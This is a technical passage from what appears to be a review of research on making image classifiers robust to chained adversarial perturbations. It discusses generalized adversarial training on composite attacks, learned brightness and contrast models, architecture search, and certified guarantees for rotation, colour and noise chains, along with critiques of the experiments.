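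The largest DINOv2 model did best, with an average attack success rate of 10.3% across the six groups of tests, compared with close to 50% for a ResNet50. Attack success rates were about 13 percentage points lower for models with ten times as many parameters, and about 3 points lower for models with ten times as much training data. The difference for training data shrank to 0.5 points once Zimmerli and colleagues accounted for larger models usually being trained on more data.

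The colour changes were random draws, with no search for the worst value and no chaining, and none of the attacks used gradients, so these results do not show resistance to CAA. Zimmerli and colleagues name gradient-based attacks as the next test of whether their trends hold. Their results do suggest that a large modern model would start out more robust than the ResNet50s in the CAA experiments. The team also fine-tuned three ResNet50s on geometric masks and found that the protection carried over to new shapes and rotations but not to new colours.

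*TaFD*'s distinction between fine noise and smooth colour shifts also matters for CLIP. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) describes a defence that corrects CLIP's input at test time. It assumes that an attack lies mainly in the finer detail of the image, so it treats a blurred copy of the image as a reliable reference. The defended model kept 57.3% accuracy against a small adversarial patch in one corner, but only 3.7% against an attack that adjusts colour curves for the whole picture, because the colour change survives the blurring and corrupts the reference. The colour attack alone defeated the defence on nearly every image, so a composite attacker who could use it would not need to add noise.

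## Training on composite examples

The obvious remedy for a model that fails under chained perturbations is to train it on them. Earlier attempts had mixed results. Rowe and colleagues' TRADES-All kept 35.3% accuracy under rotation followed by noise, while Laidlaw and Feizi's network trained on colour, flow and noise kept only 3.6% under all three. Hsiung and colleagues extend the idea to chains of six perturbations with generalized adversarial training (GAT), which trains a model on images from their attack, CAA.

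### The objective and one training step

GAT keeps the min-max objective of ordinary adversarial training but gives the attacker a larger set to search:

min over θ of E( max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), y) )

B(x) contains every image that the attacker can make from x by applying all six perturbations, in any order, each within its own budget. An exact solution would need the worst order and the worst parameters for every image. GAT uses whatever a short run of CAA finds. On CIFAR-10, one training step works like this:

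1. Take a batch of 2,048 images and choose one order of the six perturbations for the whole batch. GAT-f draws the order at random, and GAT-fs learns it with the scheduling matrix.
2. For the first perturbation, start each image at a random value within the budget and make seven Comp-PGD updates. Every image has its own parameters.
3. Pass the altered images to the next perturbation and repeat to the end of the chain.
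4. Compute the loss on the final images and update the network's weights.

During training, the attack never stops early, so every image receives all six perturbations even if the first one fools the classifier. The attack also makes seven updates instead of the ten used in testing, so its steps are larger, at about 3.6 degrees for rotation and 64 degrees for hue.

One training step of GAT-f needs 42 gradient computations for the attack (six perturbations with seven updates each) and one for the weights. A step of training against seven-step noise alone would need seven for the attack and one for the weights. A run of 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 has about 3,700 steps, so each of the 720 orders of the six perturbations is used about five times. That is probably enough, since many orders produce nearly the same images.

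### Starting from a noise-robust model

Hsiung and colleagues start from a network already trained on L-infinity perturbations, because training from random weights was unstable with so many perturbations at once. Most of the networks they trained from scratch also had lower clean accuracy. They call the further training fine-tuning, but it lasts 150 epochs on CIFAR-10 and the learning rate climbs to 0.1, a typical value for training from scratch.

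The starting point may be one reason GAT works better than Laidlaw and Feizi's training on three perturbations. The search is also easier, because each semantic perturbation in GAT has a single parameter, whereas ReColorAdv adjusts a grid of more than 16,000 colours.

Hsiung and colleagues kept the version of the network from each run that had the best test accuracy. Using the test images to make this choice probably inflates their results a little. If they ranked the versions by clean accuracy, the measure plotted in their training curves, they may not have kept the most robust one.

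Training with the standard adversarial loss gave much higher accuracy than training with the TRADES loss. With the standard loss, the ResNet50 reached 66.0% accuracy under the five semantic perturbations and 18.8% under all six, both in learned order. With TRADES, it reached 40.4% and 3.7%, the latter the same as a ResNet50 trained on noise alone. For the WideResNet34, the standard loss gave 67.8% and 20.1%, and TRADES gave 34.0% and 5.0%.

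It is not clear why TRADES did so badly. Rowe and colleagues used it successfully on composites of rotation and noise, so the loss can work for composite training. They also found that changing the weight β could shift accuracy under composition by more than six points. Hsiung and colleagues give no value for β, and a better setting might have narrowed the gap.

Training a ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with eight V100 graphics cards took 16 hours for GAT-f and 28 hours for GAT-fs. A WideResNet34 took 28 and 55 hours, respectively, on the same number of cards. These runs used between 128 and 440 GPU-hours each. The ImageNet model took about three days on 64 cards, or roughly 4,600 GPU-hours. Hsiung and colleagues trained only GAT-f on ImageNet to save time.

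### What GAT gains

The table gives accuracy in percent. The noise column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, and both chains use learned orders. The first row for each network is a noise-trained model of the same design.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Noise | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet50 | L-infinity | 87.0 | 49.2 | 21.3 | 3.7 |
| | GAT-f | 82.3 | 38.7 | 66.0 | 18.8 |
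| | GAT-fs | 82.1 | 41.9 | 66.6 | 21.8 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet34 | TRADES | 84.9 | 52.5 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| | GAT-f | 83.4 | 40.0 | 67.8 | 20.1 |
| | GAT-fs | 83.2 | 42.2 | 66.7 | 21.9 |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | L-infinity | 62.4 | 28.9 | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| | GAT-f | 60.0 | 20.9 | 38.9 | 11.8 |
| SVHN, WideResNet34 | TRADES | 90.3 | 44.2 | 34.7 | 10.6 |
| | GAT-f | 93.4 | 36.9 | 82.8 | 26.8 |
| | GAT-fs | 93.6 | 38.2 | 83.7 | 28.2 |

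GAT largely solves the semantic half of the problem on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. After all five semantic changes, the GAT-f ResNet50 still correctly classifies about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 images it originally got right. Chaining the changes also does much less extra harm than it does to the noise-trained model. Applied one at a time, the five perturbations lower the GAT-f model's accuracy by 1.1, 1.5, 4.0, 2.2 and 2.6 points, so a union adversary would leave at least 70.9% accuracy, while the chain leaves 66.0%. At least 4.9% of the test images are therefore misclassified only under the combination, compared with at least 22.7% for the noise-trained model.

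However, GAT-f fails on about four in five images under the full chain, mostly because of the noise. PGD noise alone lowers its accuracy by 39.6 points, to 42.7%. Noise and semantic changes also still reinforce each other. The semantic chain alone lowers accuracy by 16.3 points, so if the two losses were additive, the model would keep 26.4% accuracy instead of 18.8%.

Hsiung and colleagues' ImageNet results for chains of two attacks don't support their claim that GAT can make a model robust to any combination of the tested attacks. In eight of the ten ordered pairs of noise and a semantic perturbation, the attack succeeded more often against GAT-f than against the model trained on noise alone, although one of the eight differences was negligible. After a saturation change followed by noise, for example, the noise-trained model kept about 29.7% accuracy and GAT-f about 24.2%. GAT-f did better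 only when the semantic perturbation was a hue change.

On ImageNet, GAT-f scores 18.4% against a chain of brightness, contrast and noise, and the noise-trained model scores 16.2%. With hue, rotation and noise, the scores are 18.9% and 9.2%. A defender who expects noise with at most a slight change of colour would do better with ordinary L-infinity training, but GAT does better when the chain is long or contains hue.

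### Why noise robustness falls

On the CIFAR-10 ResNet50, accuracy under AutoAttack is 10.5 points lower for GAT-f than for the noise-trained model, and 7.3 points lower for GAT-fs. Clean accuracy is also almost five points lower, which could account for some of the gap. Lower clean accuracy cannot explain the SVHN results, where the GAT models have higher clean accuracy but still do six to seven points worse under noise. However, the SVHN comparison has a flaw, because the noise-trained model used the TRADES loss and the GAT models used the standard one.

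*TaFD* gives a mathematical reason to expect a conflict between noise and colour. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Small L2 noise of size ε can raise the loss by about ε times the length of g. A small colour change can raise the loss only through the part of g that points in a colour direction. A model that is insensitive to colour must therefore have a gradient at right angles to every colour direction.

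The gradient cannot be zero, because the classifier has to respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. *TaFD* expresses this as a requirement g · u ≥ C, where u is a direction that carries information about the label. Suppose C = 5 and u = (3, 4), where the first coordinate is colour. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement is (0.6, 0.8), with a length of 1. If the model has to ignore colour, the shortest is (0, 1.25). Noise of a given size can then raise the loss by 25% more, because the model can no longer use colour and has to rely more on the other coordinate.

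The same holds whenever u points partly, but not wholly, in a colour direction. The theorem covers only small changes, while GAT's hue range spans the whole colour wheel. It applies only to norms strictly between L1 and L-infinity, so it does not formally cover the noise in GAT. It also compares the best possible gradients, which a trained network may not come close to.

A more ordinary explanation may be the order in which GAT applies perturbations during training. Noise does the most damage when applied last, but random orders seldom put it last, so GAT-f mostly trains on weakened noise. GAT-fs trains on learned orders, which should keep the noise more effective, and it recovers 3.2 of the 10.5 points lost on the ResNet50.

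If this is right, always putting noise last in training should help about as much as learning the order, with almost no extra computation. Another option is to vary the training examples. Rowe and colleagues' model trained only on composites was almost ten points less accurate under noise than TRADES-All, which also trains on images with only noise added. GAT applies all six perturbations to every training image, so it may have the same weakness.

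### Does the attack used in training have to be so strong?

Hsiung and colleagues conclude from an ablation that order scheduling and Comp-PGD are both "essential" to GAT. They applied semantic changes of random size in random order to a copy of the CIFAR-10 training set, then trained a WideResNet34 against noise on those images. The table compares its accuracy (%) with that of two GAT-f models under attack chains in learned order.

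| Training images | Starting point | Clean | Five semantic | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes, then noise | Random weights | 84.9 | 12.6 | 1.6 |
| Random changes, then noise | Ordinary model | 88.1 | 28.5 | 3.9 |
| Random changes, then noise | TRADES model | 85.4 | 47.5 | 9.8 |
| GAT-f, TRADES loss | Noise-robust model | – | 34.0 | 5.0 |
| GAT-f, standard loss | Noise-robust model | 83.4 | 67.8 | 20.1 |

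The best of the three models trained with random perturbations is about 20 points behind the standard GAT-f on the semantic chain and 10 points behind on the full chain. At face value, optimising the perturbations matters a great deal.

However, it is unclear which loss was used for the training on random changes. Hsiung and colleagues describe it as regular adversarial training, but they cite the paper that introduced TRADES. If they used the TRADES loss, the proper comparison is with the GAT-f model that also used it. That model did worse than training on random changes, by 13.5 points on the semantic chain and 4.8 on the full one. The gap in favour of GAT would then come from the loss, not from Comp-PGD.

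The random changes were also at a disadvantage because Hsiung and colleagues generated them in advance. Ordinary data augmentation draws new changes each time the model trains on an image, which gives it far more variety with little extra computation. The starting point mattered at least as much as any other factor. Starting from the TRADES model instead of random weights raised accuracy under the semantic chain by 34.9 points. Worst-case semantic changes probably have some advantage over random ones against a worst-case attack, but this ablation can't show how large it is. A run with fresh random changes, the standard loss and the same starting point would measure it.

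Order scheduling is easier to judge because GAT-f is GAT without it. Under the full chain in learned order, GAT-fs is more accurate than GAT-f by 3.0 points on the ResNet50 and 1.8 points on the WideResNet34. Under the semantic chain, GAT-fs is 0.6 points more accurate on the ResNet50 but 1.1 points less accurate on the WideResNet34. Learning the order therefore helps modestly, and "essential" is too strong. It also nearly doubles the training time, and GAT-f might have improved if trained for as long.

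The gain appears to come mainly from better robustness to the noise. On the ResNet50, GAT-fs leads GAT-f by 3.9 points under PGD noise alone, which is more than it does on the full chain.

### Tests with other attacks

The main experiments test GAT against the same attack used in training, with the same six perturbations and budgets but ten updates per perturbation instead of seven. This is a fair test of whether the training worked, but it provides little evidence of how GAT would perform against attacks of a different design.

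Hsiung and colleagues partly filled this gap by including both GAT models when they compared Comp-PGD with grid search, which needs no gradients. If GAT had merely hidden the useful gradients, grid search should have been the stronger attack, but Comp-PGD was stronger. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely for the semantic changes. Hsiung and colleagues also plotted the loss of selected images across the range of each semantic perturbation, and GAT's curves were lower and flatter than those of the other models. These curves vary one perturbation at a time, so they don't test chains.

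The noise component is more worrying because the chains use PGD for speed, and AutoAttack finds more errors. On CIFAR-10, switching to AutoAttack lowers the GAT ResNet50s' accuracy under noise alone by 4 to 5 points, about as much as for the noise-trained model. On SVHN, GAT-f drops from 51.2% to 36.9% and GAT-fs from 54.1% to 38.2%, while the TRADES model drops from 53.3% to 44.2%. GAT-fs seems slightly more robust to noise than the TRADES model under PGD, but it is six points behind under AutoAttack. The 26.8% and 28.2% on SVHN's full chain are probably much too high for the same reason. Running AutoAttack as the last attack in the chain would test this directly, and Rowe and colleagues did much the same for rotation and noise.

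Sun and colleagues, who were outside the original team, used GAT to train five CIFAR-10 networks, from the small MobileNetV2 to DenseNet121. They attacked the networks with chains of semantic perturbations that could include the same one more than once. The networks kept more than 50% accuracy, so GAT's benefit extends beyond ResNet50 and WideResNet34.

On ImageNet, GAT was again the most effective of the five defences tested. But the longer chain's advantage over the original chain was also largest against GAT, where its success rate was 15 to 20 points higher. This may be because GAT had adapted to chains in which each perturbation appears once, or because it had more accuracy left to lose. The ImageNet ranking is less certain than the CIFAR-10 results because the test used only 500 images and the defences used different network designs.

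These chains don't include noise, the perturbation GAT handles worst, and Sun and colleagues found them on undefended networks. A search aimed at the GAT models themselves would probably have found more effective chains. *TaFD* (2026) compares its defence with eight others, but it leaves out GAT and runs every attack separately, so its results don't show how GAT would perform against stronger chains.

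A demanding test of GAT would apply noise last and compute it with AutoAttack, try a fine grid of hues and rotation angles, and repeat the search from many starting points. It could also add perturbations not used in GAT's training, such as flow fields and ReColorAdv. Hsiung and colleagues report no tests of either.

### Composing learned models of brightness and contrast

GAT needs a formula for every perturbation, but no formula describes the difference between a road sign in sunshine and the same sign in snow. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, learns such changes from images and then applies them in sequence.

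A model of natural variation, G(x, δ), takes an image x and a parameter δ and returns the same scene under different conditions. Robust training uses the same min-max objective as GAT, with G(x, δ) as the altered image.

When G is unknown, Robey learns it from two collections of images, such as low-contrast and high-contrast house numbers. The images don't need to be paired. A generative network called MUNIT learns to separate what an image shows from the conditions under which it appears, and to turn images from the first collection into plausible members of the second. Here δ has two dimensions, and its value determines the degree or style of the change.

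Robey compares three ways of using G in training. The first draws several random values of δ and keeps the one with the highest loss. The second uses gradient ascent to search for a δ that increases the loss. The third trains on several random values of δ. All three also train on the original images.

The gradient method was often the weakest. Classifiers trained on low-contrast SVHN images and tested on high-contrast ones reached 40.7% accuracy with the gradient method, 60.2% with a single random draw and 35.2% with ordinary training. When the training images were bright and the test images dark, accuracy was 19.3% with the gradient method, 68.2% with the random draw and 33.3% with ordinary training. Robey suggests that gradient ascent searches only near its starting point, while random draws cover the whole range.

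Training on the worst of ten draws did slightly worse than training on one draw, scoring 58.1% and 66.5% on the same two tests. The printed algorithm may explain why, since it compares the draws by their total loss over a batch of 64 images rather than image by image. These totals vary little, so the worst of ten is barely harder than a random draw.

To combine two changes, Robey feeds the output of one model into another:

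G(x, δ) = G_contrast( G_brightness(x, δ), δ )

The two models learned their changes separately, so they didn't need training pairs that differ in both ways at once. The classifiers were trained on dark, low-contrast SVHN images and the output of the two chained models. On bright, high-contrast test images, they beat the baselines by nearly 25 percentage points.

This is evidence that robustness to a combination of perturbations can come from separately learned parts. The parts can also be learned from a different dataset. A brightness model trained on German road signs raised accuracy on darkened signs in another dataset from 47.6% to 73.0%.

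These classifiers were tested on real photographs under different conditions, not against an adversary who picks the worst case for each image. Changed conditions are a milder and perhaps more common problem, and the difference may also explain why random draws were good enough here. As written, the chain uses the same δ for brightness and contrast, so it cannot vary them independently, and Robey tries only one order. The baseline with noise training used a budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255 for colour images, so it probably represented that defence poorly.

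### Searching for a robust architecture

GAT and Robey's method change how a network is trained but not its design. In *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2023) instead look for a design that withstands composite attacks without adversarial training.

Their search builds networks from small repeating units and encodes each design as 32 numbers. Training every candidate would take too long, so the candidates share the weights of one large network that contains them all. Each design's score is its average accuracy over 12 tests: clean images, each of the five semantic perturbations alone, CAA with all six perturbations, and five noise attacks. An evolutionary algorithm then recombines the best designs.

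Two shortcuts reduce the compute needed from 2.5 GPU-days to 0.5. The first merges tests whose results rise and fall together, which removes four of the 12. Sun and colleagues measured these correlations on only five designs, where even a correlation of 0.8 could easily arise by chance. The second trains a small network to predict the score from the 32 numbers. It learns first from 200 designs tested on 100 images each, then from a few promising ones tested on 5,000.

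After ordinary training, the winning design had 12.5% accuracy under CAA on CIFAR-10. The next-best design, from an earlier search for robust architectures, had 11.44%, and the hand-designed GoogLeNet had 4.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the winning design scored 2.26% and the next-best 2.21%. This CIFAR-100 gap amounts to five images in a test set of 10,000, and Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs that would show how much such figures vary by chance.

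The attack was also far weaker than the one in the GAT experiments, with a noise budget of 1/255 instead of 8/255 and one update per semantic perturbation instead of ten. At 8/255, the full chain reduced the accuracy of ordinary networks to zero in Hsiung and colleagues' tests, and there is no evidence that the new design would do much better.

The search's scoring put little weight on composites. CAA was one of 12 tests, so a 12-point gain on it counted no more than a one-point gain on every test. A search aimed at composite robustness could give CAA more weight and use a stronger version of it.

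Sun and colleagues point out that a robust design can be combined with adversarial training, but they don't report trying it. The GAT results hint that the design may matter less than the training. Under the full chain, the ResNet50 and the WideResNet34 differ by 1.3 points after GAT-f and by 0.1 after GAT-fs, while GAT adds at least 15 points to either network.

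## Provable guarantees against composed perturbations

GAT's robust accuracies were measured under particular attacks, and a stronger attack could lower any of them. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation in a stated set changes the model's prediction on a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate. Accuracy against the strongest possible attack in that set lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under any actual attack in the set.

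A certificate has to cover every value in a perturbation's parameter range, because testing many values can still miss one where the attack succeeds. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an attacker who tests a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees. If the attack fails at 30 and at 30.00009 degrees, it might still succeed at an angle in between. For a chain of perturbations, the certificate has to cover every combination of their parameters.

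### Smoothing over brightness and contrast

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, certify chains with randomised smoothing, which replaces a network's single prediction with a vote:

1. Apply many random changes to the image and record the network's prediction for each.
2. Output the most common class.
3. From the counts, compute a lower limit p on the true probability of that class.
4. Work out how far an attacker could shift the random changes before another class might win.

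For brightness, each random change is a shift drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If an attacker has already brightened the image by b, the two shifts add up, so the attacker has only moved the centre of the distribution from 0 to b. The vote cannot change as long as

|b| < σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.4, certifying every shift up to 0.4 requires Φ⁻¹(p) to exceed 1, so the network must give the same answer for just over 84% of the random shifts.

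Smoothing with separate noise on every pixel cannot certify an ImageNet image against a brightness shift of 0.4, because the shift changes all 150,528 values and has an L2 norm of about 155, far more than pixel smoothing can cover. Smoothing over the brightness parameter instead treats the shift as a change of 0.4 in a single number.

Contrast complicates the argument because it multiplies. Li and colleagues apply a brightness shift b and then a contrast factor e^k. If the attacker uses (k, b) and the random change is (k′, b′), the result is

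e^(k+k′) · (x + b + e^(−k) · b′)

This is again one brightness shift followed by one contrast factor, so the attacker's change and the random one still merge. But the attacker's contrast also rescales the random brightness shift, which alters the width of the distribution as well as its centre. Li and colleagues first bound how much the new width can lower p, and call the lowered value p̃. The certificate then requires

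√( (k/σ)² + (b/(e^(−k)·τ))² ) < Φ⁻¹(p̃)

where σ and τ are the standard deviations for contrast and brightness. To certify a whole rectangle of values, they only need to check a slightly stricter condition at two of its corners.

### Rotation and the interpolation error

Two rotations of 15 degrees do not give quite the same image as one of 30, because each rotation interpolates between pixels. The attacker's rotation and a random one therefore do not merge into a single rotation. Li and colleagues use pixel noise for the vote instead, and cover the range of angles piece by piece:

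1. Rotate the image to a series of sample angles.
2. Run the vote at each angle. It guarantees the prediction for every image within some L2 distance of that rotated image. Let R be the smallest of these distances.
3. Find an upper limit M on the distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest sample.
4. If every vote gives the correct class and M is less than R, the whole range is certified.

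Step 3 compares images at a finer set of angles and adds a margin for how fast the image can change between those angles. This saves a lot of computation because comparing two images takes far less work than a vote with up to 10,000 network evaluations. The reported CIFAR-10 experiments use 556 sample angles and 200 finer ones in each gap.

The method extends to a rotation followed by a brightness shift of up to b₀ and L2 noise of up to r. The vote then also includes random brightness shifts with standard deviation σ_b, and the condition becomes

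R > √( (M + r)² + (σ·b₀/σ_b)² )

The table gives accuracy in percent on 500 test images. The last column shows the lower of the results from random and adaptive attacks.

| Dataset | Chain | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 82.4 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Slight blur, shift up to 5 pixels, brightness and contrast ±10% | 58.2 | 67.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10°, brightness ±10% | 70.2 | 76.0 |
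| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 61.4 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, L2 noise up to 0.05 | 55.2 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| ImageNet | Blur, shift up to 10 pixels, brightness and contrast ±20% | 32.8 | 47.4 |
| ImageNet | Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20%, L2 noise up to 0.05 | 26.6 | 36.4 |

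On MNIST, certified accuracy was at least 90% for every chain of perturbations tested. On CIFAR-10, the gaps between the columns are fairly small, so the certified bounds are fairly tight. An ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept only 9.0% accuracy under attack with rotations of up to 30 degrees and brightness shifts of up to 20%.

The smoothed ImageNet model for rotation had 46.2% clean accuracy, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary model, and certifying one ImageNet image took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. The rotation certificates apply to images with everything outside a central circle blacked out. Each certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

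### Bounding all the transformed images together

A second approach uses no random votes, so its proofs hold with certainty. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, present DeepG, which handles chains of rotation, translation, scaling, shearing, brightness and contrast. For every pixel, it computes a lower and an upper limit that are linear in the parameters of the whole chain. The lower limit takes three steps:

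1. Draw random parameter values and compute the pixel's value for each.
2. Fit the closest line (or plane) that lies below all these samples.
3. Bound how far the line might rise above the true value between samples, and lower it by that much.

For one pixel of an MNIST digit rotated by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians, step 2 gives 1.07 − 0.90φ as a lower limit on the pixel's value. This line could be too high by up to 0.08, and the search has a tolerance of 0.02, so subtracting both gives a final limit of 0.97 − 0.90φ. A verifier then carries the limits through the network's layers and certifies the image if the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case.

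Treating a sequence of operations as one function avoids losing precision at each step. For scaling by up to 4%, DeepG certified 75% of images, while linear bounds computed one operation at a time certified 23%. A NeurIPS (2019) review of *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced DeepG, said the method appeared to be the first to verify non-trivial combinations of geometric transformations.

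The next table gives certified images as a percentage of those classified correctly, from samples of 100. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing.

| Dataset | Chain | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 34.0 |
| MNIST | Shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 72.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 71.4 |
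| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shearing 2% | 56.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shearing 2% | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 54.4 |

On MNIST, the longer chain has the higher figure because its ranges are narrower. The ranges are tiny by the standards of composite attacks, since a brightness shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of one of the 255 pixel levels, while Hsiung and colleagues allow shifts of 0.2. DeepG certified no CIFAR-10 images when Li and colleagues ran it with brightness and contrast changes of up to 30%.

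DeepG certified more images against shifts when the network had been trained on both shifts and L-infinity noise than when it had been trained on either alone. For shifts of up to 2 pixels on MNIST, it certified 77.0% of images for the network trained on both, 46.5% for the one trained only on shifts and 20.2% for the one trained only on noise. Balunović and colleagues point out that DeepG's limits on pixel values leave a range of possible values for each pixel, which resembles noise.

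Mohapatra and colleagues instead write the perturbation as extra layers at the front of the network, so that an existing verifier can search over its parameters. Their only continuous combination is brightness with contrast, and they limit contrast changes to 5%. Unlike Li and colleagues, they account for clipping pixel values to the valid range. They certify hue, saturation, lightness and rotation one at a time. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network, the certified range averaged about 108 degrees for hue and 10.7 degrees for rotation, but each test considered only one randomly chosen wrong class.

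A proven property of linear verifiers explains why long chains of perturbations are difficult to certify. If a linear verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every pixel-by-pixel blend of them. Blends of widely different rotations can belong to another class, so a single pass cannot certify a wide range of rotations. The verifier has to split the range into short intervals, and when a chain has several parameters, the total number of combinations to check is the product of the number of intervals for each parameter.

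In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) compute each interval much faster by replacing DeepG's iterative searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. Certifying rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10 took as little as 1.9 seconds per image, compared with 2,390 for DeepG, and both methods certified 65 of 100 images. The new method also certified 18% of Tiny ImageNet images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network without geometric training. Cohen and colleagues note that compositions fit the same framework but report results only for single transformations.

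Speed alone will not be enough to verify a chain as long as CAA's. The CIFAR-10 test split the rotation range into 20 intervals. If each of five semantic perturbations needed 20 intervals, there would be 3.2 million combinations, and verifying one image would take about three and a half days at the same speed per interval.

*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead addresses changes that have no simple formula, such as weather. It defines the change with text prompts and computes an interval within which the prediction stays the same. Li and colleagues' results may still be the best published for chains of rotation, brightness and noise.

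### Certificates for mixed L1 and L-infinity noise

Blends are useful to the defender when the perturbations are L1 and L-infinity noise, because the affine adversary's set is the convex hull of the two balls. Croce and Hein show how large that hull is. With budgets ε₁ and ε∞, where neither ball contains the other, the smallest Lp norm outside the hull is

ε₁ / ( ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q )^(1/q)

Here α is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞, and q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. In the earlier two-pixel example, ε₁ = 1.5 and ε∞ = 1, so α = 0.5. For L2 noise, q = 2 and the formula gives 1.5/√1.25, or about 1.34. The union of the two balls guarantees only 1.12. The difference grows with the number of pixels. For MNIST with ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, the hull contains all L2 noise up to 0.316, while the union contains it only up to 0.105.

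A certificate for the convex hull of the two balls requires the classifier to be affine there, meaning linear plus a constant. Networks with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, divide the space of images into regions and are affine within each one. Each region is convex, so a region that contains both balls also contains their hull. Croce and Hein use one pass through the network to compute the distances from an image to the edges of its region and to the boundaries between classes. Their training method, MMR-Universal, increases both distances.

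The same reasoning can cover attacks that use the full budget of both perturbation types. The sum of an L1 perturbation and an L-infinity perturbation is twice their average, so it lies in the convex hull of the two balls after doubling their budgets. Certifying both doubled balls within one affine region would therefore certify the composed perturbation.

In their main experiments, Croce and Hein certify the union of L1, L2 and L-infinity balls using other verifiers that are not limited to one region, so these results do not extend to the hull. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 2, 0.1 and 2/255, MMR-Universal had 53.0% clean accuracy, 36.2% accuracy under attack and 35.4% certified accuracy. Adversarial training on the same three norms had higher accuracy under attack, at 42.9%, but the verifiers could not certify any images.

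### Chains that remain without useful certificates

The certificates cover brightness combined with contrast better than any other part of CAA. Li and colleagues certify ranges that contain those Hsiung and colleagues use for both, in either order, as long as no pixel value needs clipping. The certificates also cover rotation with brightness well. None includes hue or saturation in a chain, so none covers all five semantic perturbations. Li and colleagues say that their method could in theory combine all the changes they study, but that each additional interpolated parameter would require many more samples. Two such parameters with 556 values each would require about 309,000 votes per image.

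Chains that end in L-infinity noise are the most serious gap, because noise does the most damage when it is applied last. Li and colleagues' L2 noise of 0.05 is too small to fill this gap. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by less than a quarter of a brightness level, compared with 8 levels in CAA.

Raising the L2 budget until it contains the L-infinity noise is hardly practical on ImageNet, where noise of 4/255 can have an L2 norm of 6.1. With 10,000 samples and a 0.1% chance of error, the certified distance R cannot exceed about 3.2σ, even if every sample gives the same class. Li and colleagues use σ = 0.5 for rotation, which limits R to 1.6. Reaching 6.1 would require σ of at least 1.9, but raising σ to just 1 lowers clean accuracy to 32.2%. The approach is less impractical on CIFAR-10, where noise of 8/255 has an L2 norm of at most 1.74 and would require σ of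 about 0.54, before allowing for the rotation.

DeepG's limits are easier to adapt. To add L-infinity noise after a rotation, one could lower each pixel's lower limit by 8/255 and raise its upper limit by the same amount. The resulting certificate would also cover noise added before the rotation, because the rotation can only weaken that noise. But neither Balunović and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues report such a test, and the wider limits would make verification much harder. Croce and Hein's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had no certified images with an L-infinity budget of only 2/255, although the other two norms may have contributed to this.
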